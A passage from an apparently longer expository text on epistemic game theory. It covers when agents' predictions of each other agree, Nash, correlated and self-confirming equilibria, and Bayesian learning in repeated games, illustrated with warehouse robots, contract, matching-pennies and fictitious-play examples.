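Three agents therefore need all three links. Even so, three private exchanges could in principle replace one public announcement, and C would not have to know what A and B know about each other. Larger groups can omit some links. For example, ten agents arranged in a ring need only ten of the forty-five possible links.

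If A and B have a link, then B's action is independent of everyone else's under the distribution that A and B share, for the same reason as in Theorem B. That distribution is therefore the product of the agreed prediction about B and B's joint prediction. The distribution that B shares with C is the same product, so the two distributions are identical. Repeating this argument along the links gives a single distribution for the whole group, in which every agent acts independently.

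Knowledge of rationality can also be incomplete. *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium*, an earlier version of the work, requires agents to know only that the agents they are linked to are rational. In a ring of four, A may believe that the agent opposite is irrational. Lederman shows that this knowledge need not follow the links at all. A and B may each know that the other is rational, and so may C and D, while each pair thinks the other pair is irrational.

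Nash equilibrium does not require common knowledge of rationality, since Barelli's conditions, and those of Bach and Tsakas, lead to an equilibrium without it. Polak found that the conditions of Theorem B imply common knowledge of rationality when payoffs are common knowledge, but this result concerns only one set of sufficient conditions.

### Agents that do not know their own beliefs

All the agreement results so far assume that agents know their own beliefs. For example, they assume that if A gives an event probability 0.7, A is certain that it does. People are often unsure what odds they would accept on a bet, and Lederman argues that this can be reasonable because finding out takes time and effort.

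Without this assumption, even Aumann's agreement theorem can fail. The following case, a shortened version of one of Lederman's counterexamples, has three equally likely situations.

| Situation | C turns | A considers possible | B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | right | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | left | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A always assigns probability 1/2 to C turning left, and B always assigns it 2/3, so both numbers are common knowledge. A and B still disagree, even though they start from the same prior and neither is ever certain of anything false.

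The fault is in situation 3, where A has ruled out situation 1 but thinks it may be in situation 2. In situation 2 it would not have ruled out situation 1, so A doesn't know that it has done so. The proof of the agreement theorem averages A's probability over groups of situations that don't overlap. Here, one of A's groups is situations 1 and 2, and the other is situations 2 and 3. Both contain situation 2, the only one in which C turns right, so the average counts it twice.

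Lederman replaces self-knowledge with a condition called local balancedness. It requires that each of the agent's groups can be given a weight, possibly negative, so that for every situation, the weights of the groups containing it add up to 1. If the groups don't overlap, giving each a weight of 1 meets the condition. In the table, situations 1 and 3 each belong to only one of A's groups, so both groups need a weight of 1. Situation 2 belongs to both groups, so its weights add up to 2 and the condition fails.

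Lederman replaces self-knowledge with local balancedness and still recovers the agreement theorem and a version of Bach and Tsakas's result. The agents still have to know their own actions. If we assume agreement and independence outright, as in Remark 7.1, we don't need any condition on self-knowledge.

Local balancedness is hard to describe in ordinary terms. In finite cases, an agent satisfies the condition if it is never certain of anything false and always knows what it is certain of. Beyond that, Lederman found no intuitive description, and proved that no standard logic of belief can define the condition. The result shows that perfect self-knowledge isn't essential, but it gives designers little guidance on what to build instead.

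### The dispute over the common prior

Most of these weaker conditions keep some form of common prior, and game theorists have long argued about whether that assumption is reasonable. In 1995, Stephen Morris rejected Harsanyi's argument that only differences in information can justify different probabilities. Economists let people have different preferences without asking them to justify the difference, and he saw no good reason to treat their priors differently.

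In 1998, Faruk Gul questioned what the common prior assumption means. A belief system describes what agents believe now, but Harsanyi's argument applies to an earlier time, before any of them had learned anything the others hadn't. If there was no such time, it is unclear whose beliefs the prior is supposed to describe. Aumann replied that one can state the assumption entirely as a condition on the agents' present beliefs, so it doesn't depend on an earlier time.

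Feinberg's betting theorem supports Aumann on this point, since whether there is a bet that all the agents would accept depends on their current beliefs. But the theorem doesn't answer Morris, because agents who would accept such a bet may still be rational. Each may think that the others started with the wrong prior.

Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, also doubt that the betting interpretation applies to games. It works when agents are uncertain about something outside their control, such as the weather. In a game, they are uncertain about one another's actions, and an agent that has bet on its own action has a new reason to take it. Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer to leave out agents' beliefs about their own actions, since bets can't reliably reveal them. This affects results that use a common prior, and the proof of Theorem B relies on each agent knowing its own action.

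Lederman raises a more technical difficulty. Aumann and Brandenburger let agents be certain of something false, but their definition of a common prior gives probability zero to every situation in which that happens. The definitions in Barelli and in Bach and Tsakas do the same. For example, if A's present type is certain that C will turn left, the prior must give probability zero to every situation in which A has that type and C turns right.

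Ismail tried replacing the prior with a direct assumption that the agents' predictions will be correct, and found that this generally leads to a contradiction. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each prefers a different café. The first is certain that the second will predict her choice correctly and go to the same place, so she goes to the café she prefers. The second reasons the same way and goes to the other one. They don't meet, so at least one of them predicted wrongly.

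The contradiction depends on how Ismail defines rationality. Each of his agents takes into account that the other's prediction will match whatever it chooses. In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems, an agent compares its actions while holding its prediction about the others fixed, so this contradiction doesn't arise. Ismail's assumptions are consistent in two-player zero-sum games. His proof for larger groups adds players whose best action never changes, so the third agent doesn't cause the contradiction.

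Dekel and Siniscalchi conclude that the conditions for equilibrium are often too strong to justify expecting it, and that "equilibrium behavior cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone." They think learning may justify Nash equilibrium more convincingly.

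## What do weaker equilibrium concepts allow?

Even if strategic reasoning alone doesn't lead agents to an equilibrium, it can rule out some of their actions. If all the agents are rational, this is common knowledge, and nothing else restricts their predictions, the actions that remain possible are called "rationalizable". Rationalizability is one of several concepts that keep only part of what Nash equilibrium requires.

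### Rationalizability

An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some prediction that gives positive probability only to rationalizable actions. To find these actions, we first remove every action that is not a best response to any prediction. We then remove every action that is a best response only to predictions that give positive probability to removed actions, and repeat this step until there are no more actions to remove.

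In the handover game, two robots each get 2 if they meet at the north dock and 1 if they meet at the south dock. Suppose there is also an east dock, where a robot loses 1 whatever the other does, and a west dock, where a robot gains 3 if the other is at the east dock and loses 1 otherwise. No rational robot goes east. A robot that knows this won't go west either, because going north or south has a higher expected payoff, but this reasoning doesn't rule out north or south.

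A may therefore go north, certain that B will too, while B goes south, certain that A will. A thinks B is going north because B expects to meet A there, and B thinks A is going south for the same reason. Both predictions are wrong, so the robots miss each other even though their rationality is common knowledge. In the corridor and in matching pennies, rationalizability doesn't rule out any action.

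With three agents, the result can depend on whether an agent is allowed to treat the other two agents' actions as correlated when predicting them. Bernheim and Pearce required independence in their original definitions. Lecture notes from MIT favour allowing correlation because an agent, like the newcomer in the warehouse, may know that the others share a custom without knowing which one.

An example in Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) shows that this can change which actions are rationalizable. A chooses U or D, B chooses L or R, and C chooses one of four payoff tables. All three agents receive the same payoff.

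| A and B choose | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 | Table 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| U and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D and L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D and R | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Suppose C thinks the others will choose either U and L or D and R, with equal probability. Tables 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 4 each and table 4 is worth 3, so table 2 is a best response, tied with tables 1 and 3.

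Now suppose C treats A and B as independent, and gives probability *p* to U and *q* to L. The expected payoffs are:

- 8*pq* from table 1
- 4*pq* + 4(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) from table 2
- 8(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) from table 3
- 3 from table 4

No independent prediction makes table 2 a best response. Table 2 is worth the average of tables 1 and 3, so one of those is better unless they are worth the same, which happens only if *p* + *q* = 1. In that case, table 2 is worth 8*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 2, so table 4 is better.

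For table 2 to be a best response, C must assign equal probabilities of at least 3/8 to the combinations (U, L) and (D, R). If A's and B's choices are independent, these combinations can't both have a probability above 1/4.

C's correlated prediction is also compatible with all three agents being rational. A's best response is U if it is certain of L and table 2, and D if it is certain of R and table 2. B's choices can be justified in the same way, so table 2 is rationalizable if we allow correlated predictions. The agents' predictions can still be wrong. If A chooses U because it expects L, B chooses R because it expects D, and C chooses table 2, they all get 0.

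A problem set from NYU relates the two versions of rationalizability to strict dominance. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, does better whatever the other agents do. When predictions may be correlated, the rationalizable actions are exactly those left after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones, but requiring independent predictions can rule out more. Table 2 shows an action that isn't strictly dominated but also isn't a best response to any independent prediction.

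If A and B always follow a custom that C doesn't know, the correlation between their actions comes only from C's uncertainty about the custom. It would disappear from C's beliefs if C read a record of their actions.

In other cases the correlation is in the behaviour itself. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, mention sunspots, the economists' name for events that don't affect anyone's payoffs but people can use to coordinate. A and B might choose U and L on days when a certain light is on, and D and R on other days. If the description of the game leaves out the light, we can account for it by allowing C to predict that A's and B's choices are correlated. Reading a record wouldn't remove this correlation unless C could also see the light.

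### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, we can imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own action. No agent can do better by departing from its recommendation if the others follow theirs.

In the four-table game, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between recommending (U, L, table 2) and (D, R, table 2). If the mediator tells A to choose U, A infers that B's recommendation is L, so A gets 4 by complying and 0 by refusing. The same goes for B. C's recommendation is always table 2, so C learns nothing from it and still gives (U, L) and (D, R) a probability of one half each, which makes table 2 a best response. C never chooses table 2 in a Nash equilibrium, where strategies are independent.

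Here A is certain that B will choose L, while C gives L probability 1/2. Both predictions are accurate because A has information that C lacks, as in the example of the lamp in the loading bay. In a Nash equilibrium, A and C would have to make the same prediction about B.

A correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) restates a 1987 theorem by Aumann. If agents have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge, the distribution of their actions under the prior is a correlated equilibrium.

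The proof treats an agent's own choice as its recommendation. A may have different information on different occasions when it chooses U, but each time U is at least as good as D given what A knows. If we average over all these occasions using the prior, U is at least as good as D given only that A chooses U. This is the condition for A to follow a recommendation of U. If *η*(U, *b*, *c*) is the prior probability that A chooses U, B chooses *b* and C chooses *c*, we can write the condition as

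Σ *η*(U, *b*, *c*) × [*u*(U, *b*, *c*) − *u*(D, *b*, *c*)] ≥ 0,

where *u* is A's payoff and the sum covers all combinations of *b* and *c*. The same must hold for every action of every agent.

Aumann and Brandenburger point out that this theorem describes the distribution of actions over all situations, while theirs concern the agents' predictions in one particular situation. The theorem also does not cover rational agents who think the others may be irrational.

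According to Halpern and Moses, common knowledge of rationality alone leads to correlated rationalizability. Adding a common prior leads to correlated equilibrium, and if the agents' actions are also independent under that prior, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with the finding that agents can reach a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality, because it means only that for every Nash equilibrium there is some belief system in which the agents' rationality is common knowledge.

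In subjective correlated equilibrium, each agent has its own distribution over what the mediator may recommend, so the agents need not share a prior. A posteriori equilibrium is a version in which each agent must act optimally on whatever private information it might receive. Brandenburger and Dekel showed that this version is equivalent to rationalizability. Without a common prior, therefore, correlated equilibrium restricts the agents no more than common knowledge of their rationality does.

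In matching pennies, this allows both agents to expect to win every round while it is common knowledge that both are rational. Suppose A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, A is certain that the coins match and B is certain that they differ. A common prior would rule this out, because the coins can't both match and differ. A single round would also prove one of them wrong.

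### Self-confirming equilibrium

Self-confirming equilibrium takes account of what agents observe. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe Nash equilibrium as having two requirements. Each agent's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are exactly correct. (This treats strategies as descriptions of behaviour, not as the other agents' predictions.)

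Fudenberg and Levine's concept keeps the first requirement, but beliefs need to be correct only on-path, meaning in situations that actual play reaches. Agents may be wrong about off-path situations, and different agents may be wrong in different ways. If all the agents choose at once and then see one another's actions, nothing is off-path, so the concept matters mainly in games where agents take turns.

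*Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) notes that other authors have called self-confirming equilibrium "conjectural equilibrium" or, in Kalai and Lehrer's work on learning, "subjective equilibrium." It also notes that the concept doesn't depend on what the agents know about one another's payoffs. Self-confirming equilibrium relies on evidence from play instead of reasoning about payoffs, whereas rationalizability uses only such reasoning.

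A false off-path belief can last because acting on it produces no evidence against it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call an objectively false belief a superstition. In one of their examples, an international agency sets patent policy for two countries, and a firm decides where to invest. The agency believes a country that grants no monopoly will get no investment. Its evidence comes from occasions when one country defied the policy and the firm invested only in the other. If neither country granted monopolies, the firm would invest in both, and total welfare per country would be 4 instead of the usual 3. The agency doesn't learn this because it never tries that policy.

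Even so, the outcome is also a Nash equilibrium outcome, because if the firm really did plan never to invest without a monopoly, the agency's belief would be correct and the outcome would be the same.

This works for any two agents. Suppose A has false beliefs about what B would do in situations that play never reaches. We can rewrite B's strategy in those situations to match A's beliefs, and rewrite A's strategy there to match B's beliefs. Neither change affects what happens or either agent's payoff. Each agent's beliefs are now correct, and its strategy is still a best response to them, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) credits this equivalence to Battigalli and to Fudenberg and Kreps.

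With three agents, A and B may have conflicting beliefs about C. We can rewrite C's strategy to make either belief true, but not both.

### Opposite beliefs about a third agent

Fudenberg and Kreps devised a three-player game in which this happens. The version below adds a story and uses the payoffs from *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999).

A and B have a contract that pays each of them 1. A can break it, and if A doesn't, B can. If either breaks it, an arbiter, C, awards 3 to one of them and nothing to the other, without knowing who broke it. If both keep it, C never has to act.

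Suppose A is certain that C would favour B, and B is certain that C would favour A. Each expects to get 0 by breaking the contract, so both keep it. Each is right about everything that happens, and neither sees any evidence of what C would do.

This can't be a Nash equilibrium. Let *p* be the probability that C would favour A. Breaking the contract is worth 3*p* to A and 3(1 − *p*) to B, compared with 1 for keeping it. A keeps it only if *p* is at most 1/3, and B only if *p* is at least 2/3, so no single *p* satisfies both. If *p* were 1/2, for example, each would expect 1.5 from breaking the contract.

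The beliefs needn't be certainties. If A thinks *p* is 0.3 and B thinks it is 0.7, each expects only 0.9 from breaking the contract. A and B have ample experience of each other, and may both be rational and know it, but the arrangement depends on their disagreeing about an agent they have never seen act.

The arrangement would end if A and B had a common prior and common knowledge of their predictions about C. By Aumann's agreement theorem, they would then have to give the same value for *p*, and at least one of them would break the contract.

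### When the outcome is Nash after all

If C could see who had broken the contract, C could plan to favour B if A broke it and favour A if B broke it. A's and B's predictions would then concern different situations, so both could be correct, and keeping the contract would be a Nash equilibrium outcome.

A game has observed deviators if agents can always tell who has departed from the expected course of play. According to the LSE slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, every self-confirming equilibrium of such a game has a Nash outcome if beliefs are also unitary and independent. Beliefs are unitary if one belief for each role supports everything that agents in that role do, and independent if no agent treats the others' untested actions as correlated.

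The unitary condition matters even with two roles. Suppose many robots take turns in A's role, and each can take a long route worth 1 or a shortcut, which is worth 2 if B leaves it clear. B always leaves it clear. Some robots know this and use the shortcut, while the rest think B would block it, so they never try it and never learn otherwise. Some robots therefore keep taking the long route while others take the shortcut, which can't happen in a Nash equilibrium because the shortcut is strictly better. *Learning and Equilibrium* reports that such departures from Nash equilibrium seem to occur in experiments.

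With a third agent, independence becomes a separate condition. Dekel and colleagues describe a game in which one player can stay out or enter a game with two others. For example, suppose A gets 2.5 by staying out. If A enters, it chooses X or Y while B and C each turn left or right. A gets 4 from X unless B and C both turn left, and 4 from Y unless they both turn right.

If A believes that B and C will either both turn left or both turn right, with even odds, X and Y are worth 2 each, so A stays out. If A treats their choices as independent, at least one of X and Y is always worth 3 or more, so staying out is never part of a Nash equilibrium. A may still stay out forever, because it then never sees B and C play and so never tests its belief that their choices are correlated. The agents do not disagree with each other in this case.

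Fudenberg and Levine claimed in 1993 that, in games without observed deviators, a condition called consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, would also guarantee a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved the result with a stricter condition in place of consistency. The counterexample does not affect the result for games with observed deviators.

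Agents can also correct false beliefs by experimenting. In their work on the Lucas critique, Fudenberg and Levine describe results in which enough experimentation prevents play from settling on a non-Nash outcome. In the contract game, A or B would have to break the contract now and then to see what C does. Each expects this to lower its payoff, so an agent that cares only about its next payoff has no reason to experiment.

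### What knowledge of payoffs adds

A and B might also work out what C would do from C's payoffs. Dekel and colleagues developed rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium for this. It requires agents to predict that others will act in their own interest off-path too, unless those others have already done something unexpected. An unexpected action may mean that an agent's payoffs are not what the others thought.

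Suppose C gets 0 for favouring A. For favouring B, it gets *x* if A broke the contract and *y* if B did. If *x* and *y* are both positive, A and B can both work out that C would favour B, so B breaks the contract. If both are negative, C would favour A, so A breaks the contract.

If *x* and *y* have opposite signs, C's best choice depends on who it thinks broke the contract. A and B may disagree about what C would think, so they can still make opposite predictions about its choice even though they know its payoffs.

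Even when every agent can see who has deviated, agreement can matter again once they reason about payoffs. In another example by Dekel and colleagues, A can stop and get 5, or pass the move to B. If B stops, A gets 10 and B gets 0. If B continues, A can either end the game, which gives A 0 and B 10, or let C move. C then chooses between an option that gives A 100 and B 101 and one that gives each of them -100. C gets nothing either way, so A and B can't predict its choice from its payoffs.

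A may pass to B, expecting B to stop. B stops if it thinks A would bring in C and C would choose the harmful option. But A would bring in C only if it expected C to choose the good one. If A and B shared a prediction about C, B would always do better by continuing, because A would either end the game, giving B 10, or bring in C on a prediction good enough to make B's expected payoff positive too. The outcome in which B stops is therefore possible only if A and B disagree about C. Without the reasoning about payoffs, requiring A and B to agree would not have changed the possible outcomes, because the game has observed deviators.

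The table compares the main concepts. For Nash equilibrium, it treats strategies as descriptions of behaviour.

| Concept | Predictions it permits | Must they be correct? | Must they agree? | With three or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Those that match the others' independent strategies | Yes, on-path and off-path | Yes | All observers of an agent must share one prediction about it |
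| Correlated equilibrium | Those that follow from a common prior and each agent's recommendation | Only relative to the common prior | Not if the agents have different information | Two agents can differ about a third, and joint predictions can be correlated |
| Independent rationalizability | Any that expect only rationalizable actions and treat the others as independent | No | No | Independence can rule out further actions |
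| Correlated rationalizability | Any that expect only rationalizable actions | No | No | It can permit actions that the independent version excludes |
| Self-confirming equilibrium (unitary) | Any that fit the play each agent observes | On-path only | On-path only | Conflicting or correlated off-path predictions can sustain non-Nash outcomes |

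## Can agents learn to predict one another by repeated play?

Agents that interact repeatedly can learn from what the others do as well as by reasoning. The best-known positive result is in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which considers any number of agents playing the same game infinitely many times. Each agent knows its own payoffs and sees every past action. It starts with a prior over the policies the others might be following, where a policy gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, after every possible history. The agent updates this prior by Bayes' rule and chooses a policy that maximises its expected total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less.

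If every agent's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually following (a "grain of truth"), each agent's predictions become accurate in the long run, and behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The agents don't need a common prior or any knowledge of one another's payoffs or rationality.

### How predictions merge with play

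Suppose robot A assigns probability 0.01 to the policy that C always turns left, and 0.99 to the policy that C tosses a fair coin every day to choose its turn. In fact, C always turns left. Each left turn is twice as likely under the first policy, so it doubles A's odds for that policy.

| Left turns A has seen | Odds of "always left" against "coin" | A's probability for "always left" | A's prediction that C turns left next |
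|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 0.244 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| 15 | 32,768 to 99 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Game theorists say that A's predictions "merge" with C's behaviour, because A becomes right about all of C's future behaviour, not only its next move. If C's policy involved tossing a biased coin, A would learn the bias but not how each toss would land.

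The same thing happens with any prior that gives the true policy a weight of 0.01, whatever else it contains. Such a prior gives every history at least a hundredth of its true probability. If A's predictions kept missing by a fixed amount, the probability it gave to the actual history would eventually fall below this minimum. If *q* is the true probability of a round's outcome and *p* is the probability A gave it, the expected sum of ln(*q*/*p*) over all rounds is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Each round in which A misjudges C's probability of turning left by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to this sum on average, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 230, however long the game lasts.

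A third agent doesn't make this much harder. If A assigns probability 0.01 to each of B's and C's true policies and treats the two as independent, it assigns 0.0001 to the true pair, and the limit rises from 230 rounds to 460. The hard part is having the grain of truth to begin with, because B and C are learning too, and their policies include how they react to A.

### Why the result is a Nash equilibrium

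Once the predictions have merged, the agents are close to a subjective equilibrium, the repeated-game form of self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own model, which is right about the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it. According to *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (1991), also by Kalai and Lehrer, further evidence can then only reinforce the agents' beliefs.

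When all actions are public, the agents' behaviour approximates that of some Nash equilibrium even if some of their beliefs are wrong, for the same reason as in games with observed deviators. A may expect one reaction from C if A leaves its usual route, and B may expect a different one if B leaves its own. Everyone would see which of them had left, so a single policy for C can fit both beliefs.

This can still fail if A thinks that B's and C's untested reactions are correlated. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) mentions that correlated beliefs become possible with more than two players.

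The equilibrium is of the repeated game and need not be an equilibrium of a single round. Two robots that would each gain today by pushing past the other may take turns for years, because each expects the other to retaliate if it pushes past. Which equilibrium of the repeated game the agents reach depends on their priors, and learning doesn't determine it.

### When agents see different things

Many agents see only part of what the others do. In *Subjective games and equilibria* (1993; journal version 1995), Kalai and Lehrer let each agent have its own beliefs about the game and about what it can observe. Agents that optimise given these beliefs still converge, but in general only to a subjective correlated equilibrium.

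For example, suppose A and B meet every morning in a part of the warehouse that C can't see. If they block each other, both turn left for the rest of the day, and otherwise both turn right. For C, the morning meeting works like the mediator's coin toss in a correlated equilibrium. C can learn that A and B always turn the same way, and how often they turn left, but not which way they will turn today. A and C therefore make different but accurate predictions about B, and more experience won't make their predictions agree.

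Wrong off-path beliefs also matter more here. In the contract game, no single policy for the arbiter, C, fits both A's and B's beliefs. Repeating the game every year wouldn't correct those beliefs, because C would never have to act. A patient agent with some doubt about C might break the contract once to see how C responds, but an agent that is certain has no reason to.

### Accurate predictions without common knowledge

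Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about the accuracy of predictions, so its implications for common knowledge have to be inferred. When all actions are public, the history of play is common knowledge, and a Bayesian agent's current model depends only on its prior and that history. If the priors are also common knowledge, each agent can work out the others' current models, and the models remain common knowledge after every round.

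An observer who doesn't know the priors can't do this. Suppose B also watches C and considers the same two policies as A, but initially gave "always left" a probability of only 0.0001. After ten left turns, A predicts another left turn with probability 0.956 and B with probability 0.546. B's prior also contains a grain of truth, and B will catch up in about a week. But A can't work out B's current prediction without knowing B's prior.

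Agents can reach common knowledge about their predictions without fully knowing the priors. If it is common knowledge that A and B consider only these two policies and that each initially gave the first a probability of at least 0.0001, then after 25 left turns it is common knowledge that both predictions are above 0.99. This is common knowledge only of their approximate on-path predictions, and it depends on the known lower bound on their initial probabilities.

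Repeated play can thus bring A and B to agree about C without the common prior and common knowledge that Theorem B relies on. They agree because both are approaching the truth. If the designers published the priors, the agents might have little left to learn. An agent that knew B's prior and payoffs, and that B was rational, could calculate B's best responses before the first round, except where B was indifferent.

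### Broad priors and optimal play

No prior is broad enough to include every policy the other agents might follow, so choosing a broad prior does not guarantee a grain of truth. For any method of predicting C, some policy turns left whenever the method gives left a probability of one half or less, and turns right otherwise. If C follows that policy, the method never gives C's actual move a probability above one half.

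A designer might settle for a prior that covers all reasonably simple policies. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows how this can fail in matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other is either tossing a fair coin every round, always showing heads, or always showing tails. Each gives all three policies some probability, so each would learn to predict the other if the other followed any of them.

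However, none of the three policies is a best response to such a prior. If B shows heads every time, A will notice and should start showing heads, so A's policy has to depend on what B does. One optimal policy for A is to choose a side in the first round and then always show whatever B showed in that round. The corresponding policy for B is to always show the opposite of what A showed in the first round.

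Suppose both start with heads. From the second round on, A always shows heads and B always shows tails, so A loses every round. B's switch from heads to tails rules out both constant policies, so A becomes certain that B is tossing a fair coin. A then expects to do equally well with heads or tails, so it has no reason to stop showing heads. A updates correctly and chooses a best response, but it will never learn to predict B, because its prior gave no probability to B's actual policy.

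Adding more policies to the prior doesn't help, and Nachbar explains why in a later paper with the idea of an "evil twin". For any deterministic policy that A might follow in matching pennies, there is a policy for B that runs the same calculation and shows the opposite side, so that A loses every round. This twin is no more complicated than A's policy, so a prior that covers all policies up to that level of complexity should include it. If A could learn to predict the twin, A would learn that its policy was losing and ought to change, so that policy wasn't a best response in the first place. The best response to a broad prior is therefore always more complicated than any policy the prior covers.

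Nachbar states the conflict as a theorem about three conditions that can't all hold:

- Each agent would learn to predict any policy in the set it considers.
- That set is diverse, so that if it includes a policy, it also includes trivial variations on it.
- Each agent has a best response, or something close to one, within the set the other considers.

In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, the theorem holds however much the agents care about the future. In other games, it holds if the agents are impatient enough and neither has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has such an action, so the problem does not arise there for impatient agents. Nachbar proves the theorem for two agents and says that the results extend to any finite number. In the version published in 1997, he says more starkly that each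 player will choose a strategy its opponent was certain it would not play.

This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which holds whenever there is a grain of truth. But caution alone doesn't provide one, so the agents' priors must already be partly adapted to one another before play begins. Nachbar doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that it is likely to.

Norman (2022) gives the most direct reply in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, arguing that agents only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in a diverse set. This weaker requirement can be met in an important class of games that includes coordination games. In the corridor, for example, A's evil twin is a robot that always turns to block A. The robot also blocks itself by doing this, so A has little need to prepare for it. A has more reason to prepare for an evil twin in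 matching pennies, because B would like to play exactly as the evil twin does.

Another response is to construct a prior that is guaranteed to contain the other agents' policies, which raises questions of computability. The difficulty also arises outside games. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* points out that any agent that is part of its environment has trouble including a true model of that environment in its prior.

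### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's argument depends on what the priors include. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young found games in which prediction fails whatever the priors are and whether or not the agents use Bayes' rule.

They start from a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both agents to randomize over all their actions. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, and the payoffs then stay fixed. Everyone knows the distribution of these amounts, but each agent learns only its own payoffs. The agents then play the game repeatedly, forever, seeing each other's actions and choosing exact best responses to their predictions.

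Suppose A predicts that B will probably show tails. A then shows tails for certain. If B is a good predictor, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomise. But a rational agent randomises only if it is indifferent between its actions. Say B wins 1.02 by showing tails when A shows heads, 1 by showing heads when A shows tails, and nothing otherwise. B is indifferent only if it predicts that A will show heads with probability exactly 50/101. B's method can produce only countably many predictions, because there are only countably many finite histories. If the payoff is drawn at random, the probability that any of these predictions makes B indifferent is zero.

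This simple version, which Foster and Young credit to James Jordan, works for agents that care only about the current round. Most of the proof deals with patient agents, which could use more elaborate policies, such as rewarding and punishing each other. If both agents predicted well, neither could expect to do much better than break even, because the game is almost zero-sum. An agent that heavily favoured one side would let its opponent do better than that. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires them to be indifferent, and this has probability zero. As long as the random amounts are small enough, at least one agent certainly never learns to predict, and play certainly doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

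Foster and Young set a demanding standard for prediction, since A's predictions must approach B's actual strategy, which depends on payoffs A can't see. A could make the best predictions possible from the public history and still fall short of this standard, because they would be right on average across all the payoffs B might have but wrong for almost every particular B. An outside observer may also not notice that the agents are predicting each other badly. If two agents playing matching pennies each respond to how often the other has shown heads, both end up showing heads half the time, as in equilibrium, although neither ever randomises.

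The theorem extends to more agents by adding ones whose best action never changes, so a third agent isn't what causes the failure.

Foster and Young later showed how agents can avoid this problem, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each agent holds one hypothesis about the others' policies, acts on it, and regularly tests it against their recent actions. If the hypothesis fails the test, the agent replaces it. The agents choose almost-best replies instead of exact ones, which lets them randomise without being precisely indifferent between actions. They keep searching while their hypotheses are badly wrong. Once all the hypotheses are nearly right, they rarely fail the test, so play stays close to an equilibrium most of the time.

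The search probably takes a long time, since all the hypotheses have to be good at once. If a new hypothesis has a 1 in 100 chance of being good enough, two agents who replace theirs at the same time will both succeed once in 10,000 attempts on average, and three agents once in a million.

*Learning with Hazy Beliefs* instead keeps exact best responses and adds a small random component to the agents' beliefs. In any finite game, its agents learn to play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. Both approaches need some imprecision because exact rationality prevents this learning.

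### Three-player matching pennies

Jordan's *Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (1993) includes a game in which the third agent does make the difference. A, B and C each show heads or tails. A wins if it matches B, B wins if it matches C, and C wins if it doesn't match A. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose each agent predicts from the record of past rounds, a learning method called fictitious play. If B has shown heads in most rounds so far, A expects heads and shows heads. The others predict in the same way. In the first round all three show heads, and when the record is even, an agent repeats its last action.

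| Rounds | A | B | C | Agent that loses every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | heads | C |
| 2–3 | heads | heads | tails | B |
| 4–7 | heads | tails | tails | A |
| 8–15 | tails | tails | tails | C |
| 16–29 | tails | tails | heads | B |
| 30–53 | tails | heads | heads | A |
| 54–93 | heads | heads | heads | C |

After round 1, C has seen A show heads, so it switches to tails. B then starts losing, but C has shown heads and tails equally often after round 2, so B doesn't switch until round 4. That makes A lose, but A doesn't switch until round 8, when B has shown tails more often than heads. By round 54, A has shown heads in only 7 of 53 rounds, so C expects tails and loses the next forty rounds in a row.

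From the fourth line of the table onwards, each spell lasts as long as the previous two together plus two rounds, so each spell is eventually about 1.6 times as long as the one before. A's share of heads never settles, and in the long run it keeps swinging between about 0.19 and 0.81. By contrast, with two agents and two actions each, fictitious play always brings the frequencies to an equilibrium.

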